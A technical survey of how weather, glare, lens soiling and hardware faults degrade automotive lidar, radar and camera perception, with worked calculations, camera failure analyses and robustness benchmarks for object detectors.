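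Rain continues to affect sensors after it has fallen because it leaves the road wet. A dry road scatters a laser pulse in all directions, including back to the lidar, but a film of water acts more like a mirror and sends most of the pulse onwards, so the road surface can be missing from the point cloud. If the deflected pulse hits a car and returns the same way, the lidar places a mirror image of the car below the road. Cameras record similar reflections of headlights and traffic lights. Possenti and colleagues also list highly absorbent surfaces as a cause of missing lidar echoes, and a very dark road can leave the same gap in the point cloud as a wet one.

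### Why radar resists fog and where it fails

A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are at most about 0.04 millimetres wide, and waves scatter very little off objects so much smaller than their wavelength. Lidar wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters lidar light strongly. Raindrops can be as large as a radar's wavelength, so heavy rain reflects some of the radar signal back. In a chamber test with a pedestrian dummy, *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) counted only radar points that recurred, to exclude reflections from the rain.

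Measurements in natural rain support radar's advantage, but it can be small. *4DRaL* (2026) tested place recognition, in which a vehicle works out where it is by matching a scan with stored ones. The first match was correct for the following shares of scans:

| Condition | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Night, no rain | 94.4% | 88.4% |
| Moderate rain | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Heavy rain | 87.7% | 88.1% |

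Radar's performance barely changed, as expected, but lidar still did better in moderate rain and nearly matched it in heavy rain. Place recognition tolerates missing points fairly well because it can use buildings and other large landmarks, so the gap could be wider when detecting a pedestrian at 60 metres.

Panwar and colleagues deliberately leave fog effects out of their simulated radar data. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) does the same, citing stable radar detection in real recordings and the lack of validated models of radar degradation. Both choices are reasonable, but experiments on such data cannot be evidence that radar resists fog, because the simulations are built on that assumption.

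Radar also has problems that have little to do with weather. Clutter consists of echoes from things that do not matter to driving, such as drain covers and guard rails. Multipath occurs when a signal takes an indirect path. If a car is 20 metres away and part of its echo returns off a guard rail along a 26-metre path, the signal has travelled 46 metres in total, so the radar reports a second object at half that distance, 23 metres. This ghost object moves whenever the real car moves, which makes it hard for a tracker to reject.

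Dirt and water on the radome, the plastic cover in front of the antenna, weaken the radar signal in both directions. Possenti and colleagues therefore count contamination among radar's environmental faults, even though they consider the sensor resilient to poor visibility. A car's radar might work in fog while it is clean, then lose range when slush builds up on the bumper.

### Interference between sensors of the same kind

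Active sensors can also pick up each other's signals. A lidar that receives a pulse from another vehicle 0.2 microseconds after sending its own will report an object 30 metres away, because light can travel 30 metres and back in that time. If the two lidars fire at slightly different rates, the false point jumps about from scan to scan and is fairly easy to discard. Manufacturers can also vary the timing of the pulses or give them a recognizable pattern.

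A car radar usually sends a wave whose frequency rises steadily and compares it with the echo. Another radar's wave usually sweeps through the same frequencies at a different rate, which raises the background noise and hides weak targets such as pedestrians. If the two waves rise almost in step, the radar detects a ghost object. Both kinds of interference should become more common as more vehicles carry radar, and a test with a single vehicle cannot reveal them.

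### Glare

A camera facing a low sun loses information partly through saturation, when its photosites fill with electrons and cannot record any more light. A photosite that can hold 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons has a dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest signals it can record, of about 3,300 to 1. A sunlit windscreen and a pedestrian in the shade can differ in brightness by more than that.

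The camera can shorten its exposure to keep bright areas from saturating, but this makes dark areas noisier. If a pedestrian in the shade gives 400 electrons per pixel, the SNR is about 20. An exposure 16 times shorter leaves 25 electrons and an SNR of about 4, so the daytime image is as noisy as a night scene. Many vehicle cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture both bright and dark areas, but a moving object may shift between the two exposures.

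Flare is stray sunlight that the lens reflects onto the sensor, where it appears in the image as streaks, spots or a pale veil. Suppose a pixel showing a pedestrian collects 400 electrons, a pixel showing the background collects 600, and flare adds 2,000 to each. The difference is still 200 electrons, but the shot noise on the background roughly doubles, from about 24 electrons to 51. Scratches and dust on the windscreen also scatter sunlight, so a windscreen that looks clean on a cloudy day can be nearly opaque to a camera at sunset.

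Sunlight also contains the infrared wavelengths that lidars use. *All Weather Perception* (2016) found that lidar worked better in darker conditions, because less reflected sunlight interfered with it. It also found that poor light at night harmed cameras more than bad weather did.

### Drops, mud and ice on the lens

Fog obscures far objects more than near ones, while mud on the lens hides both equally. The mud also stays in the same part of the image as the vehicle moves, so a pedestrian who walks into the covered area disappears until the vehicle or the pedestrian has moved far enough. A vehicle can remove mud by cleaning its lens, but it can't remove fog from the air.

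Anything on the front of the lens is far out of focus, so a speck smaller than the lens opening blocks only part of the light from each direction and leaves a soft, dim patch. A larger one can hide a region completely. A water drop bends light, which blurs or distorts the image behind it. Condensation blurs the entire image. Ceccarelli and Secci list dirt, sand, ice and condensation as lens problems, but note that ice and condensation can also affect the camera body, and then there may be no image at all.

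Front cameras commonly sit behind a part of the windscreen that the wipers can reach, but the surround-view cameras used for parking and close-range driving are exposed. In *SoilingNet* (2019), Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues consider cameras much more sensitive to soiling than other sensors. They created images with opaque and transparent soiling for WoodScape, a public collection of surround-view recordings. *SoildNet* (2019) distinguishes grass, fog, raindrops, dirt and splashes of mud, with mud at night as a separate case.

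Different kinds of soiling often occur together. In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) divide the image into tiles and estimate how much of each tile each type covers, since a label for the main type alone would ignore the rest. The vehicle can use the location of the soiling to determine which camera needs cleaning and whether the covered area is sky or road. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates mud, which dries and stays put, from water and foam, which move across the lens. Some of the foam comes from detergent, so cleaning can briefly add to the soiling.

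### What fog and rain chambers can reproduce

In a weather chamber, engineers can repeat the same scene at a chosen severity, which they can't do on a road. For *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), Li, Duthon and colleagues used Cerema's facility to measure how a lidar's performance changes with fog density, and trained a model to predict the lowest visibility at which the lidar can still measure a distance. *LIBRE* (2020) compared many lidars in a Japanese chamber with a 200-metre track, rain of up to 80 millimetres an hour and a 6-kilowatt xenon lamp to simulate sunlight.

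The settings are less exact than they look, especially for rain. Xia and colleagues report measurements that the European project ROADVIEW took at CARISSMA's outdoor track in Ingolstadt, Germany, and at Cerema's PAVIN platform.

| Facility | Rain setting (mm/h) | Measured rain (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
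| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

Two tests "at 50 millimetres an hour" could therefore differ by a quarter in actual rainfall. Rain is also uneven within a facility. At a third facility, Xia and colleagues measured rainfall at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area, with the system on a single setting. Average rainfall along different lengthwise paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour, so moving a test car one metre sideways could have doubled its exposure. The spray also had more small, slow drops than natural rain. *LIBRE* shows another artefact, "rain pillars", columns of false lidar points under the sprinklers.

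Test chambers also tend to produce extreme rain. The indoor hall at CARISSMA, described in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), produces 16 to 98 millimetres an hour over an area of 50 by 4 metres. In the 2024 pedestrian test, 16 millimetres an hour counts as heavy rain, and Xia and colleagues recorded natural rain of 0 to 20 millimetres an hour over a year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. Results at 98 millimetres an hour show where a sensor breaks down but are a poor guide to how it performs on an ordinary wet day. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), which uses sprinklers on CARISSMA's outdoor track, partly addresses this by publishing the measured drop sizes, wind and visibility along with the data from its two types of lidar, its radar and its cameras.

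Most test chambers are too short to reproduce the effects of driving speed or the dirty spray thrown up by traffic, and better sprinklers would not fix this. Rain that falls vertically at 7 metres a second hardly touches the upright lens of a parked car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car runs into the drops at 28 metres a second, and its lens meets about four times as much water per square centimetre as flat ground does, ignoring the air flow around the car. The sensors in chambers are also often stationary, and they tend to be clean and fairly new. A five-year-old car on the road may combine a scratched windscreen, a low sun and salt spray, which could cause problems together even if each is harmless alone.

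### Recordings from real weather

Recordings made on the road include the effects of speed and mixed conditions, but researchers can't control how severe the conditions are. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) introduced one of the best-known collections, which contains data from lidar, radar, and standard, far-infrared and gated cameras. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which excludes most of the light scattered by nearer fog. According to Panwar and colleagues, the collection covers about 10,000 kilometres of driving. They also describe CADC, with 7,000 frames from snow, and ACDC, with 4,006 images from fog, rain, snow and night. ACDC pairs each image with one of the same place in clear weather, but the traffic differs between the two, and nobody measured how dense the fog was.

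The effect of weather is hard to isolate, as a recent study shows. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) drove a research car with five cameras over four types of route and tested three detectors on 30 images from each combination of route and condition. Only the campus route had a set of images in good light. The table gives average precision (AP), averaged over eight kinds of object and several overlap requirements.

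| Campus route | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 41.7% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| Direct sunlight | 29.7% | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| Fog | 36.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Rain | 38.8% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Snow | 30.9% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

Co-DETR and SAM3 both scored higher in fog than in good light. Fog does not improve image quality, so the foggy images must have contained easier objects, or perhaps the fog hid distant objects so well that the labellers left them out. With 30 images per condition, a few difficult scenes can move a score by several points. YOLOv8 and Co-DETR each dropped 12 points in direct sunlight, which is consistent with glare, but SAM3 gained 4 points on the same images.

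The results of further training are clearer, because the detectors were compared on the same images. On the highway in fog, YOLOv8 scored 16.8%. After Gohari and colleagues trained it on other images from their recordings, with labels from SAM3, it scored 45.5%. The foggy images therefore contained much more usable information than the original detector could extract, although part of the gain may come from familiarity with the same roads and cameras.

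Weather labels are also a poor guide to how much is visible in an image. K-Radar, a public collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings, sorts its 58 sequences by type of weather. *RAF* (2026) sorted them again by visibility in the camera images. The view was clear in 21 sequences and partly covered in 28. In the remaining 9, snow, rain or fog covered the entire image and no objects were visible.

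## Degraded images and images that have lost their meaning

Ferreira and colleagues call a sensor failure an anomaly when it is so severe that the image loses its "semantic value" and any decision by the network may be wrong. Anomalies differ from sensor noise in that a better detector cannot solve the problem. A better detector could find more cars in K-Radar's partly covered images, but not in an image that contains no trace of them.

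If an image has lost its meaning, a correct answer can only be luck. A network that outputs "stop" for every black frame is right whenever the camera happens to face a stop sign. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless count a monitor's alarm over a damaged image as an unnecessary intervention if the network's answer happens to be correct. They make an exception only for objects of a class the network never learned, but by their own definition of an anomaly, they should make the same exception for black frames.

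The categories also overlap. Noise is defined by its cause, an anomaly by its consequence, and a distributional shift by its difference from the training data, so one image can be all three. The same research group has since varied the categories. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, put noisy sensors under distributional shift, along with changes in external conditions, and do not list anomalies separately. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SiMOOD*, return to the original five kinds and cite a white paper by the chip maker onsemi for anomalies. That paper, *Evaluating Functional Safety in Automotive Image Sensors* (2018), sorts faults by whether they affect pixels, rows, columns, whole frames or the transmission, not by whether the image keeps its meaning, so the distinction is a working convention among researchers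 and not an engineering standard.

### A fault analysis of the camera

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to anticipate failures. They list every way a component might fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst ones. In a common version, they rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A cracked lens rated 7, 3 and 4 would score 84. If they don't know whether to rate its frequency 3 or 6, the score could equally be 168, which makes the ranking unreliable.

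Ceccarelli and Secci used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways each of the five parts of a generic front camera can fail, and checked the list against the literature. For each failure, they recorded the part, its input and output, and whether the camera produces an "altered image" or "no image". With a dead pixel, for example, light enters the image sensor and raw data leaves it, but the image is altered. When the image signal processor stops responding, raw data enters it but nothing leaves, so there is no image.

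| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, up to all black or all white | Altered image | Partial correction; extremes are easy to detect but hard to restore |
| Lens | Blur, broken vibration reduction | Altered image | Deblurring software |
| Lens | Crack or scratch | Altered image | Detection by software; hard to restore |
| Lens | Dirt, rain, flare | Altered image | Removal by software |
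| Lens and body | Condensation, ice | Altered image (lens) or no image (body) | Heated lens, designs that prevent condensation |
| Lens and body | Salt water | Altered image (lens) or no image (body) | Protection against corrosion |
| Lens and body | Heat | Altered image or, if the body fails, possibly no image | Rugged camera |
| Lens and body | Water inside | No image | Suitable casing |
| Lens and body | Sand, wind | Altered image | Suitable casing |
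| Body | Electrical overload | Altered image or, more likely, no image | Reliable circuits |
| Bayer filter | Missing or faulty filter | Altered image | Prevention through reliable parts |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, dust spots | Altered image | Detection and correction on the chip or in software |
| Image sensor | Banding | Altered image | Dithering (adding a fine pattern) |
| Image sensor | Bright lines from lidar | Altered image | Already rare with current technology |
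| ISP | No response | No image | Easy to detect; image is lost |
| ISP | Failed demosaicing | Altered image | Hard to restore |
| ISP | Failed correction of colour fringes, distortion, noise or sharpness | Altered image | Correction by other software |

The list has 26 failure modes, but the original table has 35 entries because some modes affect two parts or have two possible effects. Of these entries, 27 result in an altered image and 8 in no image. "Altered image" covers everything from one dead pixel to an entirely white frame, so it includes both sensor noise and semantic corruption. "No image" differs from semantic corruption because a computer can detect that a frame is overdue, whereas a black frame arrives on time and in the right format.

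Ceccarelli and Secci had no data for risk ratings, so they ran object detectors and a simulated car on damaged images instead. Those experiments provide evidence of how severe the failures are but not of how often they occur, so a manufacturer cannot use the analysis to decide whether to spend money on lens heaters or on better circuits.

Some entries in Ceccarelli and Secci's list fit a photographer's camera better than a vehicle's. They attribute black and white frames to a broken shutter, diaphragm or iris, and mention zoom mechanisms and dust that settles on the sensor during maintenance. Vehicle cameras usually have a sealed lens with a fixed opening and control the exposure electronically, so a black frame more likely comes from a wrong exposure setting or a failed chip. An FMEA based on a real product's parts would probably produce a somewhat different list.

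The mitigations also have limits. Dithering normally treats false steps between similar shades (banding) and would do little against stripes from uneven readout. Deblurring software estimates the sharp image and can guess wrong. Ceccarelli and Secci conclude that mitigations exist for essentially every individual failure, but that nobody has coordinated them into a defence against the whole list. Coordinating them is difficult because deblurring amplifies noise and noise reduction adds blur.

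FMEA normally covers one failure at a time, but real cameras can have several at once. The tool *SiMOOD* searches for harmful combinations among 175 artificial perturbations in a driving simulator. In one example, the detector found a pedestrian under either of two perturbations alone, but the two together could cause a hazard even at lower intensity. The order of the perturbations also slightly changed the resulting image. These results come from one detector and variations on one fixed scenario, so they show that mild faults can combine dangerously but not how often they do.

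### Cases near the boundary

No single brightness level separates a degraded image from a meaningless one. Ceccarelli and Secci multiplied brightness by factors from 0, which makes the image black, through 1, which leaves it unchanged, to 15, which makes it almost white. Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 40 and the road behind it has 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. A factor of 0.3 turns these values into 12 and 18, and software can restore most of the difference by scaling them back up. A factor of 0.02 rounds both values to 1, so the car can no longer be distinguished from the road. A factor of 7 has the same effect because both values reach the maximum of 255. But it would also turn two darker objects with values of 10 and 15 into 70 and 105, making them easier to tell apart, so a frame can lose one object and keep another.

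Real underexposure does more damage than this calculation suggests, because read noise does not decrease with the light. Ferreira and colleagues classify changes in brightness as distributional shifts and black images as anomalies. An image that gradually darkens must therefore move from one category to the other at some point, but they do not specify that point.

Fog fits their definition of noise because it is interference from the environment, yet they classify the foggy and snowy images in their benchmark as distributional shift. Both labels are defensible, since fog lowers contrast, which is one of their examples of a shift. But whether foggy images differ from the training data depends on how much fog that data contains, and even a network trained on plenty of fog can't detect a car that is completely hidden by it. A single label for the whole image also doesn't account for distance,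 because the same image may be merely degraded for nearby objects and meaningless for distant ones.

A frozen frame fits neither definition well, because the image has not deteriorated and still has a clear meaning. Its only defect is that it is out of date. If a vehicle is driving towards a stationary obstacle at 30 metres a second, a frame that is half a second old makes the obstacle appear 15 metres further away than it is.

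Software that knows a frame's age can partly correct for the delay. It can adjust the positions of stationary objects for the distance travelled since the exposure, but it cannot add a pedestrian who has since stepped off the kerb. Without the frame's age, it has no basis for correcting anything. Ceccarelli and Secci mention that a failed distortion correction can freeze the image, but their table has no separate entry for frozen frames. onsemi considers a repeating frame an obvious error, but one that could be catastrophic in a rear-view system.

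A uniform shift moves the whole image without damaging any object in it. In a simple camera model, an object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears x pixels from the centre of the image:

x = f × X / Z

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the image shifts sideways by 100 pixels, software misplaces an object 50 metres away by 100 × 50 / 1,000, or 5 metres. That is more than the width of a traffic lane, so a car directly ahead appears to be in the next lane or beyond it. For an object 10 metres away, the error is 1 metre.

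A vertical shift can be worse. A system with a single camera may estimate an object's distance from the gap in the image between the horizon and the point where the object touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the gap is f × 1.5 / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance in metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the gap is 30 pixels for a car 50 metres away. An upward shift of 10 pixels reduces the measured gap to 20 pixels, so the software places the car 75 metres away.

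Whether a shifted image has lost its meaning depends on the task. It can still be used to tell whether a pedestrian is in view or what a traffic sign means, but not which lane a car is in. Guerin and colleagues simulated an emergency-braking system that stops the car when the box around a pedestrian overlaps a fixed region of the image. A large enough shift could move the box out of that region, and the car would then fail to brake for a pedestrian whom the detector had correctly recognized. This would also count as a failure under average precision (AP) if the labels stayed in place. A car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away is 36 pixels wide in the example above, so after a shift of 100 pixels its box would not overlap the labelled one.

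The consequences of a wrong answer also depend on the task. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. A standard classifier test counts each mistake as one error.

An image can lose its meaning without losing any information. If a fault moves every pixel to a random place, nobody can recognize anything in the frame, although its average brightness, overall contrast and range of colours do not change. Software that knew the new order could still put every pixel back. An image should therefore count as recoverable only if the system that receives it can recover it in the time it has.

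The same applies to milder damage. After the further training by Gohari and colleagues, YOLOv8 could use content in foggy images that the original detector could not. The boundary between degraded and meaningless images depends on the software as well as the image and the task, so a software update can change it.

### Using or rejecting a damaged image

A vehicle can use degraded input with less confidence. It can slow down, keep a greater distance, wait for an object to appear in more frames before trusting the detection, or rely more on other sensors. The vehicle has to reject meaningless input, because giving that input less weight does not make it correct.

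Suppose a radar with a typical error of 1 metre correctly places an obstacle 50 metres away, and a camera has a typical error of 2 metres. A standard way to combine their measurements is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the radar 80% of the weight and the camera 20%. If the camera's frame is half a second old and places the obstacle at 65 metres, the combined estimate is 53 metres. The formula assumes that errors scatter around the true value, but at a constant speed the old frame places the obstacle 15 metres too far away every time. Giving the camera less weight would reduce the error but not remove it, and this is not possible if the camera is the only sensor.

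A monitor that rejects usable images can stop a vehicle unnecessarily. Guerin and colleagues added a monitor to their braking system that stopped the car when image contrast was too low or when bounding boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with 12 kinds of image damage. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the scenarios. The monitor prevented half of them, but it also reduced the system's availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80%. The simulated car could stop instantly, and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, not the danger that so many sudden stops would pose to traffic behind on a real road.

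A drone that has to make an emergency landing cannot just stop where it is. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, software picked possible landing zones from an aerial image, and a monitor rejected any zone in which it found a road or a building. If no zone was left, the drone would by default stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when zones were judged individually, but only about a third when the measure was where the drone would actually land, because it sometimes rejected a safe zone when the alternative was worse. An image that is too poor for normal flight may still be the best basis for a landing.

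### When mild damage is the greater danger

Mild damage is often more dangerous than severe damage because it is easier to overlook. Ceccarelli and Secci consider entirely black or white images easy to detect, and think the same is probably true of an image signal processor that has stopped responding. According to onsemi, a system can easily identify catastrophic corruption, but a fault that gradually corrupts the data over many frames may be completely invisible to checks outside the sensor. The company sells sensors with built-in checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. If a film of dirt removes 0.01% of the remaining contrast with each frame, successive frames look the same. After 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes at ten frames a second, 37% of the original contrast is left.

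Severe damage is not always easy to notice, however. Each simple check covers only some kinds of damage:

| Damage | Check that can catch it | Checks that it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Average brightness | Checksum, frame counter |
| Frozen frame | Frame counter, exact comparison with the previous frame | Brightness, contrast, sharpness |
| Image shifted by 100 pixels | Comparison with another camera or with a visible part of the vehicle | Brightness, contrast, frame counter |
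| Scrambled pixels | Similarity of neighbouring pixels | Average brightness, overall contrast |
| Slight blur | Sharpness, although a plain wall also scores low | Brightness, frame counter |

Checking whether consecutive frames are exactly identical can reveal a frozen image because the random noise of a working camera makes two identical frames very unlikely in normal light. A frame counter works only if the camera numbers each frame when it takes the picture, because if a later stage puts new numbers on old frames, the count looks normal. onsemi also recommends counting rows and columns, which reveals missing ones, but notes that the receiving computer has virtually no way to verify that the rows and columns arrive in the right order.

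The total danger from a type of fault depends on how often it occurs, how often the vehicle fails to detect it, and how often an undetected fault causes harm. In a hypothetical example, a fleet has 10 cases of black frames and 1,000 dirty lenses. The vehicles fail to detect 1% of the black-frame cases and 50% of the dirty lenses. An undetected black-frame case has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and an undetected dirty lens has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 from black frames and 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5 from dirty lenses. Dirty lenses are therefore expected to cause ten times as many accidents, although each undetected one is 500 times less likely to cause an accident than an undetected black-frame case.

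If the vehicles also missed half of the black-frame cases, those cases would cause 2.5 accidents and be the greater danger. A vehicle can miss them if it lacks even a simple check, and Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated car kept driving when every image was black. Mild damage can also be harmless even if it goes unnoticed, since most of the scratches and dirt in their tests barely affected the detectors. Doing this calculation with real values would require the same failure statistics that Ceccarelli and Secci lacked for their risk ratings.

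Detecting a failure helps only if the vehicle can respond safely. A car that loses its only camera in a bend at 100 kilometres an hour may detect the black frame at once and still leave the road, whereas it might have been able to steer by a blurred image.

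## Tests of detection models on corrupted recordings

To measure how much a blurred lens or a dead pixel reduces a detector's accuracy, researchers use software to simulate the fault in recorded images in which people have already labeled every car and pedestrian. They then run the detector on the clean and altered versions and compare the scores. The labels still apply because, as *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) points out, objects stay where they are when a sensor malfunctions. Unlike a road test, this method gives every detector the same images with the same fault at the same strength.

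The labels also stay in place when the damage has removed every trace of an object. A detector then loses points for missing an object that no software could have found, so a low score on nearly white images does not necessarily mean the detector is poor.

### Corruption error

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern for later tests. They applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, includes three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

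Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each kind of damage, they add up a classifier's error rates at the five levels and divide the sum by AlexNet's. The average of the 15 results is the mean corruption error (mCE), and a lower value is better. The error rates in this example are invented:

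| Classifier | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Newer network | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 265 |

The newer network's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%, and its error rate is lower than AlexNet's at every level of corruption. But across the five levels, corruption raises the newer network's error rate above its clean rate by a total of 145 points, compared with 130 for AlexNet.

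ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, made 45% fewer errors on clean images (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). Its mean corruption error (mCE), which measures errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, was 76.7%, so its advantage on those images was only about half as large. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate without becoming noticeably better at handling corruption.

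ImageNet-C is a rough model of the corruption in a vehicle's camera images. Its fog, for example, is a random cloud texture laid over the photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the software cannot reproduce this because ImageNet's photographs have no depth data.

### Six car detectors and 130 camera failures

Ceccarelli and Secci, of the University of Florence, used the same method to test the camera failures on their list. They left out failures that produce no image, failures without one definite effect, such as heat damage, and a few that they considered very rare or that did not apply to the camera. They turned the rest into 130 settings, including 36 pictures of dirt, 25 levels of blur and 16 pictures of scratches.

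Ceccarelli and Secci tested six detectors on KITTI street images and counted only cars. Four of the detectors use single images: FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50 (here a detector built on that network). The researchers retrained these four and tested them on 480 images not used in training. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use pairs of images from a stereo camera and also estimate a three-dimensional box around each car. The researchers tested these two as published on 500 pairs, damaging only one image in each.

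The table gives average precision (AP) for three of the single-image detectors. Where several pictures showed the same kind of damage, the worst result is in brackets after the average.

| Damage | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| Dirt | 86% (78%) | 88% (78%) | 86% (78%) |
| Scratched lens | 83% (68%) | 87% (72%) | 82% (60%) |
| Raindrops on the lens | 71% (38%) | 74% (41%) | 67% (21%) |
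| Colour fringes, mild | 23% | 53% | 56% |
| Colour fringes, strong, with blur | 0.8% | 14% | 7% |

Dead pixels and banding did little harm, lowering scores by at most about 4 points, when ResNet50 dropped from 88% to 84% with 500 dead pixels. Flare was much worse, reducing FastBox from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%. When Ceccarelli and Secci blurred the images by averaging over 10-by-10-pixel squares, no detector scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the vehicles.

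The colour fringes appear when the image signal processor fails to correct chromatic aberration. With strong fringes and blur, FastBox fell from 86.6% to 0.8%. Removing the colour from the images also left most of the detectors below 10%, although people easily recognize cars in black-and-white films. None of the six detectors had been trained on images with altered colours, so they may have come to depend on normal colours.

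Stereo detectors have an additional weakness, because they calculate distance from small differences between the two images. With the mild fringes in one image, Disp R-CNN still scored 80% for flat boxes, but its score for three-dimensional boxes fell from 58% to 2%. A stereo camera calculates distance as

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the sideways shift of the object between the two images. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.5 metres, a car 25 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If a colour fringe makes that 21 pixels, the calculated distance is 23.8 metres, an error of 1.2 metres. A box around a car 4 metres long can be off by only 0.7 metres along its length before it fails KITTI's 70% overlap test. A one-pixel error can therefore turn a correct detection into a miss.

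### Weaknesses of the Florence experiment

Some of the differences are probably due to chance. A black vertical line through one image raised Disp R-CNN's three-dimensional score from 57.9% to 63.1%, for no obvious reason. Scores for two-dimensional boxes were steadier, and no type of damage raised them by more than 2 points. The 4-point loss from dead pixels is therefore probably real, but not much larger than chance variation.

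The simulated dirt, scratches, rain and ice are pictures laid over the street image, and they do not reproduce the blur of real dirt or the way a real raindrop distorts the view. The average score also depends on which pictures are used. ResNet50 averaged 67% across five pictures of rain, but its scores on them ranged from 21% to 87%.

The demosaicing failure is the least credible test. To simulate it, the software split every pixel into its colour components, which doubled the height and width of the image. Four detectors scored 0%, DSGN crashed, and Disp R-CNN scored 89%. Ceccarelli and Secci blame the image size for some of these failures. A real camera whose demosaicing fails would probably still produce an image of the normal size, so the 0% scores are not evidence of how a detector would perform in a real failure.

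Two other settings are hard to interpret. The lowest blur level averages over a single pixel, which leaves the image unchanged. The strongest noise, which Ceccarelli and Secci call excessive, has a standard deviation of 5. That would be mild on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the corresponding signal-to-noise ratio is unclear.

Damaging only one stereo image is a fair test of a cracked lens but not of fog or low sun, which affect both lenses. The detectors are also old and small by current standards, so their exact scores should not be applied to a modern vehicle. The experiment is still good evidence that the loss of AP can differ greatly from what a person would expect from looking at the image.

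### Benchmarks for lidar and combined sensors

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, extended the method to detectors that use lidar, cameras or both. They defined 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and tested 24 detectors on three public driving datasets. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise, oddly shaped objects, a lidar and camera shaken out of alignment, and a sensor whose data is stuck at the previous moment.

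Motion-related errors reduced detection accuracy the most. The vehicle moves during the fraction of a second a lidar takes to complete a scan, so software uses the vehicle's estimated position to correct the location of each point. Dong and colleagues added small errors to that estimate, which distorted the whole point cloud. Unlike fog or dirt, this fault leaves the sensor's measurements intact.

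Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, and those that combined lidar and camera were the most robust. Among the combined detectors, however, there was a trade-off between robustness to damaged images and robustness to damaged point clouds. A network that relies mainly on lidar loses little accuracy when the camera fails but much more when the lidar fails. Dong and colleagues warn that average scores are not directly comparable between types of detector, since camera noise does not affect a detector without a camera.

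*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 models on eight kinds of corrupted lidar data, including missing beams, false points from another lidar (crosstalk), and missing echoes from dark vehicles. Some of the models detect objects, and others perform segmentation, which assigns every point to a class such as road or car. In the table, a value of 100 means that the segmentation model GFNet made as many errors as a baseline model, MinkUNet.

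| Damage | GFNet on KITTI data | GFNet on nuScenes data |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 131 | 66 |
| Jitter from vehicle motion | 62 | 153 |
| Missing beams | 99 | 113 |
| Crosstalk | 199 | 45 |

Under crosstalk, GFNet made twice as many errors as the baseline on KITTI data but fewer than half as many on nuScenes data. The ranking also reversed for fog and jitter. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32, but the datasets also differ in location and recording method, so the lidar may not be the only reason. Whatever the cause, an engineer has to test candidate models with the vehicle's own lidar to find out which makes the fewest errors under crosstalk.

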